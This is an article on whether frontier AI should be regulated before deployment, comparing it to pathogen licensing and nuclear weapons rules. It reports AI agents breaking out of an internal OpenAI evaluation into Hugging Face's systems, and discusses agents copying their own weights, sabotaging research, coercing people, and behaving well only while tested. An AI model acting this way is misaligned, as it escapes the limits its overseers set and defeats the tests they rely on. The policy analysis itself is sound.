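# Gain-of-function and weapons research as precedents for regulating frontier AI before deployment

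## What it means to regulate a hazard before deployment

Pre-deployment regulation places legal duties on a technology's maker before anyone outside the maker's organisation can use it. The debate over frontier artificial intelligence (AI), the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, concerns how far governments should oversee the way companies train, test and use these models internally. Supporters of such oversight often cite two precedents: research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and the building of nuclear and biological weapons. Governments control both long before a finished product exists. Opponents reply that AI is more like electricity or the internet, and that rules should apply to how people use it.

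In this debate, development is everything a developer does with a technology before outsiders can use it, including training, testing and the developer's own use. Deployment is release to users outside the developer. AI companies also use the term "internal deployment" for their own staff's use of a model, often one the public has never seen. Internal deployment before a release still counts as development.

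### Rules at the point of sale

Most product rules apply at sale or use. A recent example is the European Union's AI Act, which covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) points to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before then.

Inspecting a product only when it goes on sale makes sense if it harms nobody until someone uses it. A toaster with bad wiring starts no fires in its box at the factory, so an inspector can safely wait until the maker offers it for sale. After the sale, recalls and lawsuits deal with defects the inspector missed. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists the usual instruments: standards, audits and inspections, liability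 for injuries, and labels or certificates that tell buyers what they could not find out alone. Some rules come only after an accident, as when regulators introduced new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers that halt a falling market, after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

Some rules apply earlier, and their justifications differ. City inspectors visit an apartment block during construction, and an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, complains that putting up such a block involves more public oversight than building a frontier AI model. But a half-built block endangers few people beyond the site. Inspectors come early because a weak joint is easy to see before the plaster goes on and hard to see afterwards, so an early visit is the easiest way to prevent future harm.

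The case for early rules is stronger when a hazard exists as soon as someone makes it. A virus that spreads more easily than its natural parent can infect a technician on the day she makes it, even if nobody meant to take it out of the building. A regulator can't catch it at the point of sale because it is never sold.

Both justifications appear in arguments about AI. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for government intervention at the development, deployment and post-deployment stages. They reasoned that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities spread quickly to other people. This is largely the building inspector's reasoning that checks should come early because faults are hard to fix later. Chan (2025) went further in *AI models can be dangerous before public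 deployment*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He argued that development and internal use can also endanger the public, and that companies should at a minimum test a model before their staff use it widely.

### Stages in three fields

The table lists the usual steps of a pathogen experiment, a nuclear weapon and a frontier AI model side by side. It marks the earliest step in each at which people outside the project could be harmed.

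| Step | Pathogen experiment | Nuclear weapon | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposal | Material production (outsiders first at risk) | Training |
| 2 | Funding | Design | Testing (outsiders first at risk) |
| 3 | Laboratory work (outsiders first at risk) | Testing | Internal deployment |
| 4 | Publication | Stockpiling | Release |

Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as giving bacteria the ability to make insulin. A reply to the online forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* argues that every invention gives matter some new function, and that the important question is how dangerous the function is. The political dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*,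 dated 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. To qualify as DGOF, research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, which include easier transmission, a changed range of hosts, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct agent. It must also be capable of serious consequences for society, such as an uncontrolled outbreak that puts enough people in hospital to disrupt the health system.

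Research on a dangerous pathogen puts outsiders at risk only once laboratory work begins. The pathogen can then escape through an infected worker, waste, air or a lost sample, which is called a laboratory leak. To prevent leaks, laboratories rely on containment, meaning barriers that keep a hazard inside the place where people study it. Biosafety levels (BSLs) are four graded sets of these precautions, from BSL-1, for microbes that seldom make healthy people ill, to BSL-4, for the deadliest agents. Publishing the research adds another risk, because readers may learn how to repeat it.

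Under the American rules, a scientist who wants federal money must first state in writing whether the experiment could fall into the dangerous category, and an outside body must review any borderline proposal before an agency funds it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* proposes similar rules for AI, under which governments would decide which systems are too risky to build, and developers would have to give safety guarantees before they started.

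A nuclear weapons programme can endanger outsiders as soon as it starts producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. In 1957 a fire in a reactor at Windscale in England, which made plutonium for British bombs, spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. Bomb tests, which come later in a programme, have scattered fallout much more widely. The state that builds the weapon also keeps it, so a rule that applies at sale would have no effect. States that want to restrain one another have to focus on materials, tests and stockpiles instead.

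For a frontier AI model, the steps are less familiar. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that a model learns from its data and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights and has the computers to run them has the model. During testing, the developer measures what the model can do. Many models now work as AI agents, which can act as well as write. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), who directs a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, compares an agent to a person operating a computer.

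The AI column is marked at testing because of an incident in July 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that on 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that the intruders were its own agents, which ran on one released and one unreleased model and had been acting in an internal evaluation. Hugging Face was not involved as a customer and had taken no part in the test.

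The mark could arguably go a step earlier, at training. The Centre for Future Generations stresses that thieves could take a dangerous model, or staff could leak it by mistake, even if the company never releases it. It likens deliberately making dangerous models for safety studies to gain-of-function research. But stolen weights injure no one until somebody runs them. Theft is better understood as a release that the developer did not choose, whereas the agents in July did their damage while OpenAI was still running them.

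Internal deployment can last a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before the public could use it, and that a company may never release a model. Staff can use such a model for anything from legal paperwork to designing its successor. Researchers worry most about the second use, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) builds its definition around it. Under that definition, a model is internally deployed if it does privileged work in the developer's research or infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. Under the usual definition, a model stops being internal on its release day, although its job inside the company may not have changed.

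Existing rules partly address internal deployment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for information on how a developer has used its model, including to build other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither text specifies what a developer must disclose about internal deployments. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act itself covers internal deployment.

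### How an argument from precedent works

Someone who argues from precedent starts with a case that already has a rule and reasons to a case that lacks one. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A rule governs activity A.
2. Certain features of A justify the rule.
3. Activity B has the same features.
4. Nothing else about B defeats the justification.
5. Therefore a similar rule should govern B.

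People who make such arguments often leave the second premise unspoken. If a government adopted a rule for reasons of secrecy or prestige, or if the rule failed at its purpose, the precedent does not support copying it. An opponent can also grant every similarity between A and B but reject the fourth premise, and with it the conclusion, for instance because B brings benefits that A never did or because an inspector cannot see B.

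The choice of features also determines how much the argument can prove. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a specialist in nuclear disarmament argues that the nuclear age is a precedent for AI because leaders have a duty to listen when the scientists who build a technology warn that it threatens humanity. The shared feature, a warning from insiders, gives leaders a reason to pay attention but does not tell them which measures to take, such as inspecting laboratories or capping the size of models. Toner picks a feature that bears more directly on policy. Regulators look inside pathogen laboratories, chemical plants and financial firms because activity inside those industries is itself risky, and she believes the same is now true of AI companies.

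Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from precedent but reach the opposite conclusion. Leaving military AI aside, they think AI accidents should be compared to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. The physics is much the same, but the damage from a carelessly run power station falls mainly on the country operating it, and there has never been an arms race in reactors.

Four features matter most for the comparison with pathogens and weapons:

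- Harm before release: the hazard can reach outsiders while its maker still holds it, so a rule that begins at sale begins too late.
- Self-spread: once out, the hazard multiplies without further human help. A virus does this and plutonium does not, since fallout drifts but never breeds. Software is cheap to copy, though normally a person has to do the copying. An AI agent that copied itself to new machines unprompted would have the feature in full.
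- Irreversibility: nobody can call the hazard back. This holds for an epidemic strain and, in practice, for weights that many strangers have downloaded. It weakens the case for relying on lawsuits, because a court can award money but cannot undo the event.
- Costs to people who did not consent: the buyer of a toaster takes a small risk in return for toast, while the neighbours of a laboratory take a risk that somebody else chose for them.

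Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation can be justified when firms can pass the cost of accidents on to others. They attribute the poor safety records of early steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants to this, and credit regulation with making firms bear the cost themselves.

An activity can have some of these features without the others, which affects how strict a rule the precedent can support. A chemical plant can poison a town that never agreed to the risk, even before the plant sells anything, but a toxic cloud does not reproduce. Governments inspect and license chemical plants without forbidding chemistry. The American ban on federal money for DGOF research is stricter and addresses a hazard with all four features. If frontier AI has only two of them, harm before release and victims who did not consent, the chemical plant may be the closer precedent, and it supports inspection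 far better than it supports a ban.

### The dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, powerful in the way electricity is, whose benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They therefore support regulators who concentrate on use, with an exception for transparency duties. They would rather strengthen society's defences and its capacity to recover, which they call resilience, than restrict who may build models. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply from 2026, rejects the comparison with electricity, arguing that earlier inventions assisted human thought while AI imitates it. Other critics object that rules on use leave development ungoverned. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, judged that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. A year later, after SB 53 had been enacted, Charnock and colleagues still described outside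 oversight of internal deployment as limited. Toner thinks the Hugging Face break-in exposed this gap. The legal scholar Klonick (2026), writing about the same event in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that talk of an AI gone rogue is self-serving hype that steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

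## The case for governing development as pathogen and weapons work is governed

People who want governments to regulate frontier AI during development tend to share one argument, though few of them set it out in steps:

1. Some technologies can harm outsiders while their makers are still developing them.
2. Because of that danger, governments already license, inspect or forbid such work at the research stage.
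3. Frontier AI can also harm outsiders during development.
4. Therefore rules that begin at release begin too late for frontier AI.

The conclusion is about when to regulate and leaves open how strictly. Someone who accepts it might want accident reporting by companies, inspections, a licence for each large training run, a pause until tests improve, or a ban on some kinds of model. Choosing among these takes further premises, such as that a regulator could recognise a dangerous project in advance. Opponents mostly attack the third step, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they liken AI to electricity. Supporters disagree about the remedy, and most ask for much less than a ban.

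### How an unreleased model could hurt people

Chan's post for METR, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, is the most direct defence of the third step. He argues that checks just before sale suit cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, starting when the developer first has it. Thieves could steal the weights or the methods for making them. An employee could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. An AI agent with goals its developer never intended could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. A test just before release does not prevent theft, and it comes too late if staff are already using the model.

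He also argues that training is harder to reverse than release. If a company withdraws a public model, or tells its staff to stop using one, the risk from that use ends. But thieves can still take a trained model that nobody is using, much as they could take a virus sample from a freezer. The company can delete the weights, just as a laboratory can destroy a strain, but the danger lasts until it does, or for good if somebody has already copied them.

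Anderljung and colleagues also argued that the risk of a model being stolen before release is a reason to consider requiring licences for development. They added that internal use and trials with paid testers already blur the line between development and deployment.

Their evidence that models leak is weaker than it looks. Both they and David Janků, who wrote the Centre for Future Generations article, cite LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Within a week, users had broken Meta's terms by posting its weights on several public websites. But Meta was already giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, so the leak doesn't show that outsiders can take a model that a developer keeps to itself.

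Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, worried more about what companies do with unreleased models. A company might use a model with unintended goals for AI research and then lose control of it. A few people might also use unreleased models to gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed. Stix and colleagues drew lessons from other safety-critical industries on how to govern internal deployment. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 has since provided a real example of the risks from unreleased models, though it came from a test rather than from theft or staff use.

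Janků gives a different reason for acting early, which is that tests may miss a dangerous model. Some abilities are discovered only after public release. A capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Others can also train a model further after it passes its tests, and Janků reports that removing its safeguards this way can cost as little as 200 US dollars.

These points don't all favour rules on development. If a danger appears only after release, regulators could respond by watching released models more closely. To argue from weak tests to early rules, Janků also has to claim that some models are too dangerous for anyone to build. His call for governments to rule out some systems in advance depends on that claim. One proposal he points to would regulate AI agents that plan over long periods. But officials would have to choose which systems to forbid before those systems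 existed, so they would have less evidence than a tester has.

### A licence to handle dangerous pathogens

The argument also needs examples of governments that control research itself, and these are uncommon. Anderljung and colleagues note that governments usually require a licence to sell or operate something, such as a medicine, but seldom to develop it. One exception is experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States because even a test flight is risky.

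Another exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may keep certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a think tank report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined the programme for lessons about AI. It drew on government reviews and interviews with three former officials of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

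The CDC runs the programme together with an agency of the Department of Agriculture. Their list contains more than 80 pathogens and toxins. Apart from a few exemptions, no laboratory may possess, use or transfer a select agent without registering, which amounts to getting a licence, and each registration covers only the agents it names. The process works as follows:

1. The laboratory appoints a "responsible official", who must make sure that it follows the rules.
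2. The FBI checks the background of this official and of everyone else who will work with the agents.
3. The laboratory writes plans to prevent theft, protect its staff from infection and respond to accidents.
4. Government inspectors visit before the laboratory can register, again every three years, and at least once in between, often without warning. They also come after a loss, a release or a worker's exposure to an agent.
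5. If the laboratory breaks the rules, the government can suspend or revoke its registration, and the laboratory must then stop using the agent at once. Violations can also lead to civil or criminal penalties.

Even registered laboratories need separate government approval for some experiments, including giving a select agent drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control and combining the SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19.

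All of this applies to a vial in a freezer, whether or not anyone plans to sell a product. One of the former officials explained that the risk with select agents comes from an ingredient scientists need to do the research, whereas with cars or financial products it comes from what the research produces.

This explanation only partly fits AI. Training a model takes mostly chips and data, which are harmless in themselves, and any danger comes from the trained model. The closest equivalent of a select agent is a finished model on a company's servers. The select agent programme is therefore a better precedent for licensing whoever holds a dangerous model than for licensing whoever starts to train one.

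### How well the licence works

Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably made Americans safer, since no national rules on using select agents existed before it. Between 2003 and 2016 the government suspended or revoked 10 registrations for serious violations, and about 300 institutions held a registration in 2016. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call this a reasonably high proportion, though it is about 3 per cent over 14 years and may be lower, because more than 300 institutions may have held a registration at some point in that period. These figures show that the government acted on serious violations, but not how many infections or thefts the programme prevented, because there is no earlier record to compare them with.

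The record on restricted experiments gives clearer evidence that the rules stopped particular experiments scientists wanted to do. From January 2014 to December 2021 the programme received 113 requests for approval. Officials decided that 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment and refused 8 of them because the work could have made a human disease harder to control. (Anderson-Samways and Acharya's summary gives the number of refusals as about 10.) The rules affected few laboratories, since only 9 of the 276 registered institutions were proposing or doing this kind of work.

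All three former officials thought registration worked well, although each had been an inspector in the programme, which may have influenced their view. One of them, now a senior official at a high-containment laboratory, described a colleague who faced a year's wait to register. In surveys of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, more than 20 per cent said the rules hampered their collaborations, and about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. A later literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the programme had held back innovation.

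Three details in *Catching bugs* matter for any AI regulator that copies the programme:

- A laboratory can ignore its own test results. Dugway, a US Army facility, shipped anthrax even though its internal tests had shown that the concentration was still above the permitted level. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect that Dugway would have found an outside test harder to ignore. AI companies also do much of their own testing.
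- Surprise visits find more. A study of about 2,250 violations found that unannounced inspections revealed more high-risk ones than scheduled inspections did. Surprise may matter less in AI, because a company can train a model to do well on a known test whenever the inspector arrives.
- Inspectors need expertise. Most of the programme's inspectors have advanced degrees, often in microbiology, but one former inspector complained that some come straight from university and get five days of training. Governments have found it hard to hire AI experts, so an AI inspectorate could have more trouble.

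### Pathogens that nobody has made yet

The programme's main weakness is that it works from a list of pathogens that experts already know to be dangerous. A scientist who makes an unlisted virus more dangerous generally doesn't need to register. Anderson-Samways and Acharya regard such engineered pathogens as the biggest biological risk, and all three of their interviewees agreed that the programme handles them poorly.

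American officials have known about this gap for years. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered whether regulators could replace the list with predictions of how dangerous a microbe is, based on its genetic sequence. The committee concluded that such predictions would not be reliable enough for decades, and perhaps for more than a century. It also warned that a method for predicting dangerous sequences would help people design them. A government committee revived the idea of judging risk case by case in 2015, but little came of it. According to one interviewee, CDC officials feared being blamed. If a laboratory follows a checklist and has an accident, the agency can point to the checklist, but if an inspector misjudges the risk, the agency may be liable.

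The US government has policies on engineered pathogens, but they apply through federal funding. A private laboratory that used its own money to enhance an unlisted virus could fall outside both these policies and the rules for listed pathogens.

Canada closes this gap with a single licence requirement that applies no matter who funds the work. The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act forbids anyone, including government bodies, to knowingly carry out a "controlled activity" without a ministerial licence. Controlled activities include possessing, producing, storing and transferring a pathogen or toxin. A laboratory that wants to do research must also submit a plan for managing its risks, including those from research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Staff must tell the licence holder about any work that could make a human pathogen more virulent or easier to spread.

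The Canadian system is broad, but its strictness varies. It sorts pathogens into four risk groups and requires a licence from the second group up. The Government of Canada (2019) counted 986 licences, including 916 for the second group and 2 for the fourth, the most dangerous. Canada also applies tighter rules to a list of especially sensitive agents and prohibits work on the smallpox virus. Regulations under the Act (Government of Canada, 2015), last amended in March 2026, exempt some laboratories from the licence requirement.

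Canada's system is the closer precedent for AI. Nobody has handled a new frontier model before, so a list of known dangers will tend to be out of date. The Canadian licence makes a laboratory think about what it might create as well as what it already has. But there is less evidence on how well it works than there is for the narrower American system. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a favourable article in *Science* and one interviewee's weak impression that Canada's system was good, and they give no Canadian figures on accidents, refusals or revoked licences.

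### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Proponents of this argument discuss nuclear weapons much less than pathogens. Chan mentions "developers of nuclear technology" in one sentence, alongside pathogen researchers, to argue that both must take strong security measures long before anyone uses what they make. This comparison supports measures such as locks, guards and background checks, which AI companies could adopt without limiting what they build.

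*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risk of AI disasters, instead treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause a catastrophe and both need liability rules that work before one happens. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful during development, even without inspections, because the company knows it will have to pay for an accident. The paper also recommends borrowing the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated activity. It acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear one.

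The paper cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found that officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. Serious safety problems persisted despite compliance on paper. A licence for AI development could fail in the same way if companies learned to produce the right documents.

### How strict the rules should be

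Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, makes one of the most alarming comparisons but proposes the mildest remedy. In *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), an opinion piece for the Washington Examiner, a conservative American publication, he compares AI companies to virologists who did dangerous experiments without adequate safeguards. He describes this summer's AI break-ins as the industry's own "lab leaks" and cites a statement in which 1,370 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI's abilities could outrun human control.

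Borelli supports the US ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research but rejects "that same extreme approach" for AI. He wants companies to be required to report harmful AI incidents, and he wants a presidential order on AI cyber threats to also cover systems that companies use only internally. He thinks the government may eventually need "speed limits" and brakes on development, but that a slower pace would be futile unless China accepted it too.

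He never explains in detail why AI deserves gentler treatment than virology. He says American companies should be free to continue building AI responsibly, so he probably thinks AI's benefits are much larger. If so, he accepts that AI's risks resemble those of dangerous pathogen research but thinks society would lose more by stopping AI development.

The table sets out the claim on which each author relies most and the remedy that each proposes.

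| Author | Main claim | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* | A model can harm outsiders before release | Earlier tests, better security, more disclosure |
| Stix and colleagues | Companies use unreleased models out of public view | Governance of internal deployment |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Models can have unexpected dangers, and thieves can take them before release | A licence to release the riskiest models, and possibly to develop them |
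| Anderson-Samways and Acharya | Governments already license dangerous research, with some success | A licence for high-risk development, plus inspections and possibly a pause |
| Centre for Future Generations | Tests before release can miss dangers | A ban on some systems and safety guarantees before companies build others |
| *Catastrophic Liability* | AI could cause disasters comparable to nuclear accidents | Liability rules and safety cases |
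| Borelli, Washington Examiner | AI has already had its own "lab leaks" | Mandatory incident reports and a way to limit the pace |

Pathogen law gives the most support to a licence with inspections. The United States and Canada both license research before it leads to any product, and American inspectors have used their powers. American laboratories must already report any theft, loss or release to the government, so Borelli's demand for mandatory incident reports is modest by the standards of the field he cites.

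An AI licence could be fairly narrow. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. They would require a licence only for the riskiest AI, and in 2023 they thought licensing existing models might burden developers more than the risks justified. They also worried licences would favour large companies, and suggested subsidies to help small ones comply. Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was less hesitant and called for a licensing regime that would take account of how much computing power a company used to build a model.

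Precedents for a pause are harder to find. The American government can stop a laboratory's work overnight, but only at that laboratory and usually because it broke the rules. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest slowing or pausing AI development when there is too little evidence to judge whether the risk is acceptable. They draw this idea from the Select Agent Program's failure to assess unfamiliar dangers, and they acknowledge that some of their lessons for AI don't rest on evidence from the programme. A pause may still be sensible, but the case for it has to rest on how uncertain AI's risks are, because pathogen licensing offers no example of a whole field stopping until scientists could measure its dangers.

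Calls to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, go further than any pathogen licence. Pathogen law contains bans, but they are narrow. Canada forbids work on the smallpox virus, whose effects are well known, and American officials refused eight experiments after reading a proposal for each. Nobody has built superintelligence, so officials enforcing a ban would have to decide which projects were likely to lead to it. Janků's proposal to forbid certain types of system faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The July 2026 ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research is a closer match, because it also covers pathogens that scientists have yet to create. But the largest AI companies pay for their models mainly with private money, which a ban on federal funding wouldn't affect.

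## The case for governing use and building resilience

Opponents of development-stage rules can accept that AI may cause harm and will keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the fullest case against such rules in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing indefinitely. They deny that ability is dangerous by itself, so they want governments to monitor where people use AI.

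### Why they look to deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor see two steps between a capable model and a catastrophe. The model first gains power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, and people then lose control of it. They think those who fear superintelligence treat the first step as nearly impossible to prevent and concentrate on training AI to have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit how much power a model gets.

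In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to hand over power slowly, because a system has to do well at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and redesign it rather than give it a more important job.

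Narayanan and Kapoor also think harm often depends on facts the developer doesn't have. When someone uses a model to write a persuasive email, the developer can't tell whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. The rest of a phishing attack takes place outside the model, so they would put the main defences there too, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

Testing before release can miss faults. The medical software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no use as a warning. An inspector who saw only the internal results might have approved the tool.

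These examples show why a regulator can't stop at release, but they all concern products in use, so they provide little evidence about what might go wrong inside the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless made no exception for those risks when they wrote in 2025, "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed," a sentence quoted in TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*.

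### Limiting who may build

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear policy, for any attempt to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Supporters of governing use and building resilience doubt that limits on AI development can last. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, and governments can easily afford to train models. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. Officials could monitor the data centres where companies train models, but as training gets cheaper they would have to monitor more places.

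Supporters of this approach also worry that a country that relies on keeping models scarce will have little protection if thieves copy the weights or a rival learns to train its own, especially if the country has neglected its other defences.

Their last complaint is about legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count the prediction of an AI catastrophe among those beliefs. They think many scholars opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill for this reason.

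In place of nonproliferation they propose resilience, and they group the measures under four heads:

- General strength: protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- Groundwork: research on AI risks, technical experts in government, and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems.
- Direct defences: early-warning systems, reports of accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.
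- Wide access: more competition, open model releases, and several regulators instead of one.

They believe the first three would help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that wide access could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend it cautiously and are ready to change course. However, a government that changed course could restrict later models but not those already downloaded.

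A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal where law professors discuss recent scholarship, takes the essay to imply that new AI safety laws would be premature and aimed at the wrong targets. That reading is a little too strong, because transparency rules, accident reports and whistleblower protection would all need some law and would affect AI developers both before and after release.

### Ordinary and extraordinary measures

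The American journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of this picture where the economy is concerned but not where safety is. He argued that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary regulation, including rules that stop companies selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replied in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. They gave three signs that a measure is extraordinary:

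1. It restricts people because of predicted harms, before there is clear evidence of them.
2. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure can be extraordinary without showing all three signs, but the more signs it shows, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary testing before release low on the scale, because it could give defenders time to prepare. They regard American export controls on chips as modest. They object most to a licensing regime in which the government decides which models may be released.

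They then compare AI with nuclear weapons. Restraining the spread of those weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These limits have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI, and they think rivals, especially states, can match the best models within months.

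Kapoor and Narayanan offer encryption as their own precedent. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. They concede that the history is mixed, since terrorism with dynamite led Americans to accept wider FBI surveillance.

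Encryption is a good warning against restricting a useful tool because criminals might use it, but a weaker guide to hazards that arise during development. Writing encryption software doesn't endanger the neighbours, whereas a virologist who enhances a virus may infect them herself. The second sign is missing when a government regulates her laboratory, because the laboratory would be directly responsible for a leak. A statute on how AI companies contain their own agents during tests would show even fewer of the signs, because the harm has already happened, an AI company caused it, and a legislature would have passed the rule in the normal way.

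### After the July incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved somewhat in this direction. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter in September 2026, they admit that the original essay paid too little attention to safety risks during development and evaluation. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

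Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree about the remedy with many AI safety researchers, who mostly saw the incidents as a failure of alignment, which means training a model to behave as its makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in AI control, meaning limits people set outside the model, such as restricting which computers it can reach. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI didn't use them. They expect control to need much more investment as agents improve.

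They want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for standards of organisational governance so that companies adopt the controls that already exist. Compulsory standards would regulate development, since they would apply to a company's internal tests. In that case, the disagreement with Chan or with Stix and colleagues is fairly small. The larger dispute is with people who would limit who may build a powerful model, or how powerful it may be.

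They have conceded less on their general theory. They had predicted that problems with AI would come to light gradually, and they believe the incidents support this, because the agents did little serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. That is a fair reading of these incidents, but we can't tell from a few clumsy agents whether more capable ones would also be easy to detect. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and wrote that resilience, the most neglected defence, "must become central".

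### Is a model like a pathogen?

The first objection to the precedents is that a virus can infect someone as soon as it exists, while a model on a server does nothing until somebody runs it. This objection would fail if evidence showed that models harm outsiders during ordinary development work, before release and without being told to.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, cite this summer's cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites as evidence that safeguards at release can come too late, since the attacks happened during research and testing. They write that the models involved had not been released. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was already public, but this hardly affects their argument, since OpenAI was running both.

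In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering and thinks talk of autonomous machines lets the company escape responsibility. She may be right about the cause. But careless staff also cause laboratory leaks, and that is no reason to leave laboratories unregulated. If ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents, a law requiring them would have been worth having.

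A related objection concerns AI that helps people make biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that turning a dangerous microbe into a weapon takes much more work. Soviet scientists sent samples and detailed instructions for an anthrax weapon to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce it, and its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. AI supplies more written instructions, which leave out the skills that people learn by practice.

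She warns against making regulation the first response to a new technology and prefers to disrupt weapons programmes through export controls and inspections. Her argument would weaken if studies of people using AI in real laboratories showed novices completing the difficult steps. It also applies only to deliberate weapons, because an accidental outbreak doesn't require anyone to mass-produce the pathogen or work out how to spread it.

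### What limits would cost

The American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research affects a small part of biology. A limit on how capable a model may become would affect every use of that model, from translation to drug research. So even if AI and gain-of-function research were equally dangerous, limits on AI would hold back more useful work.

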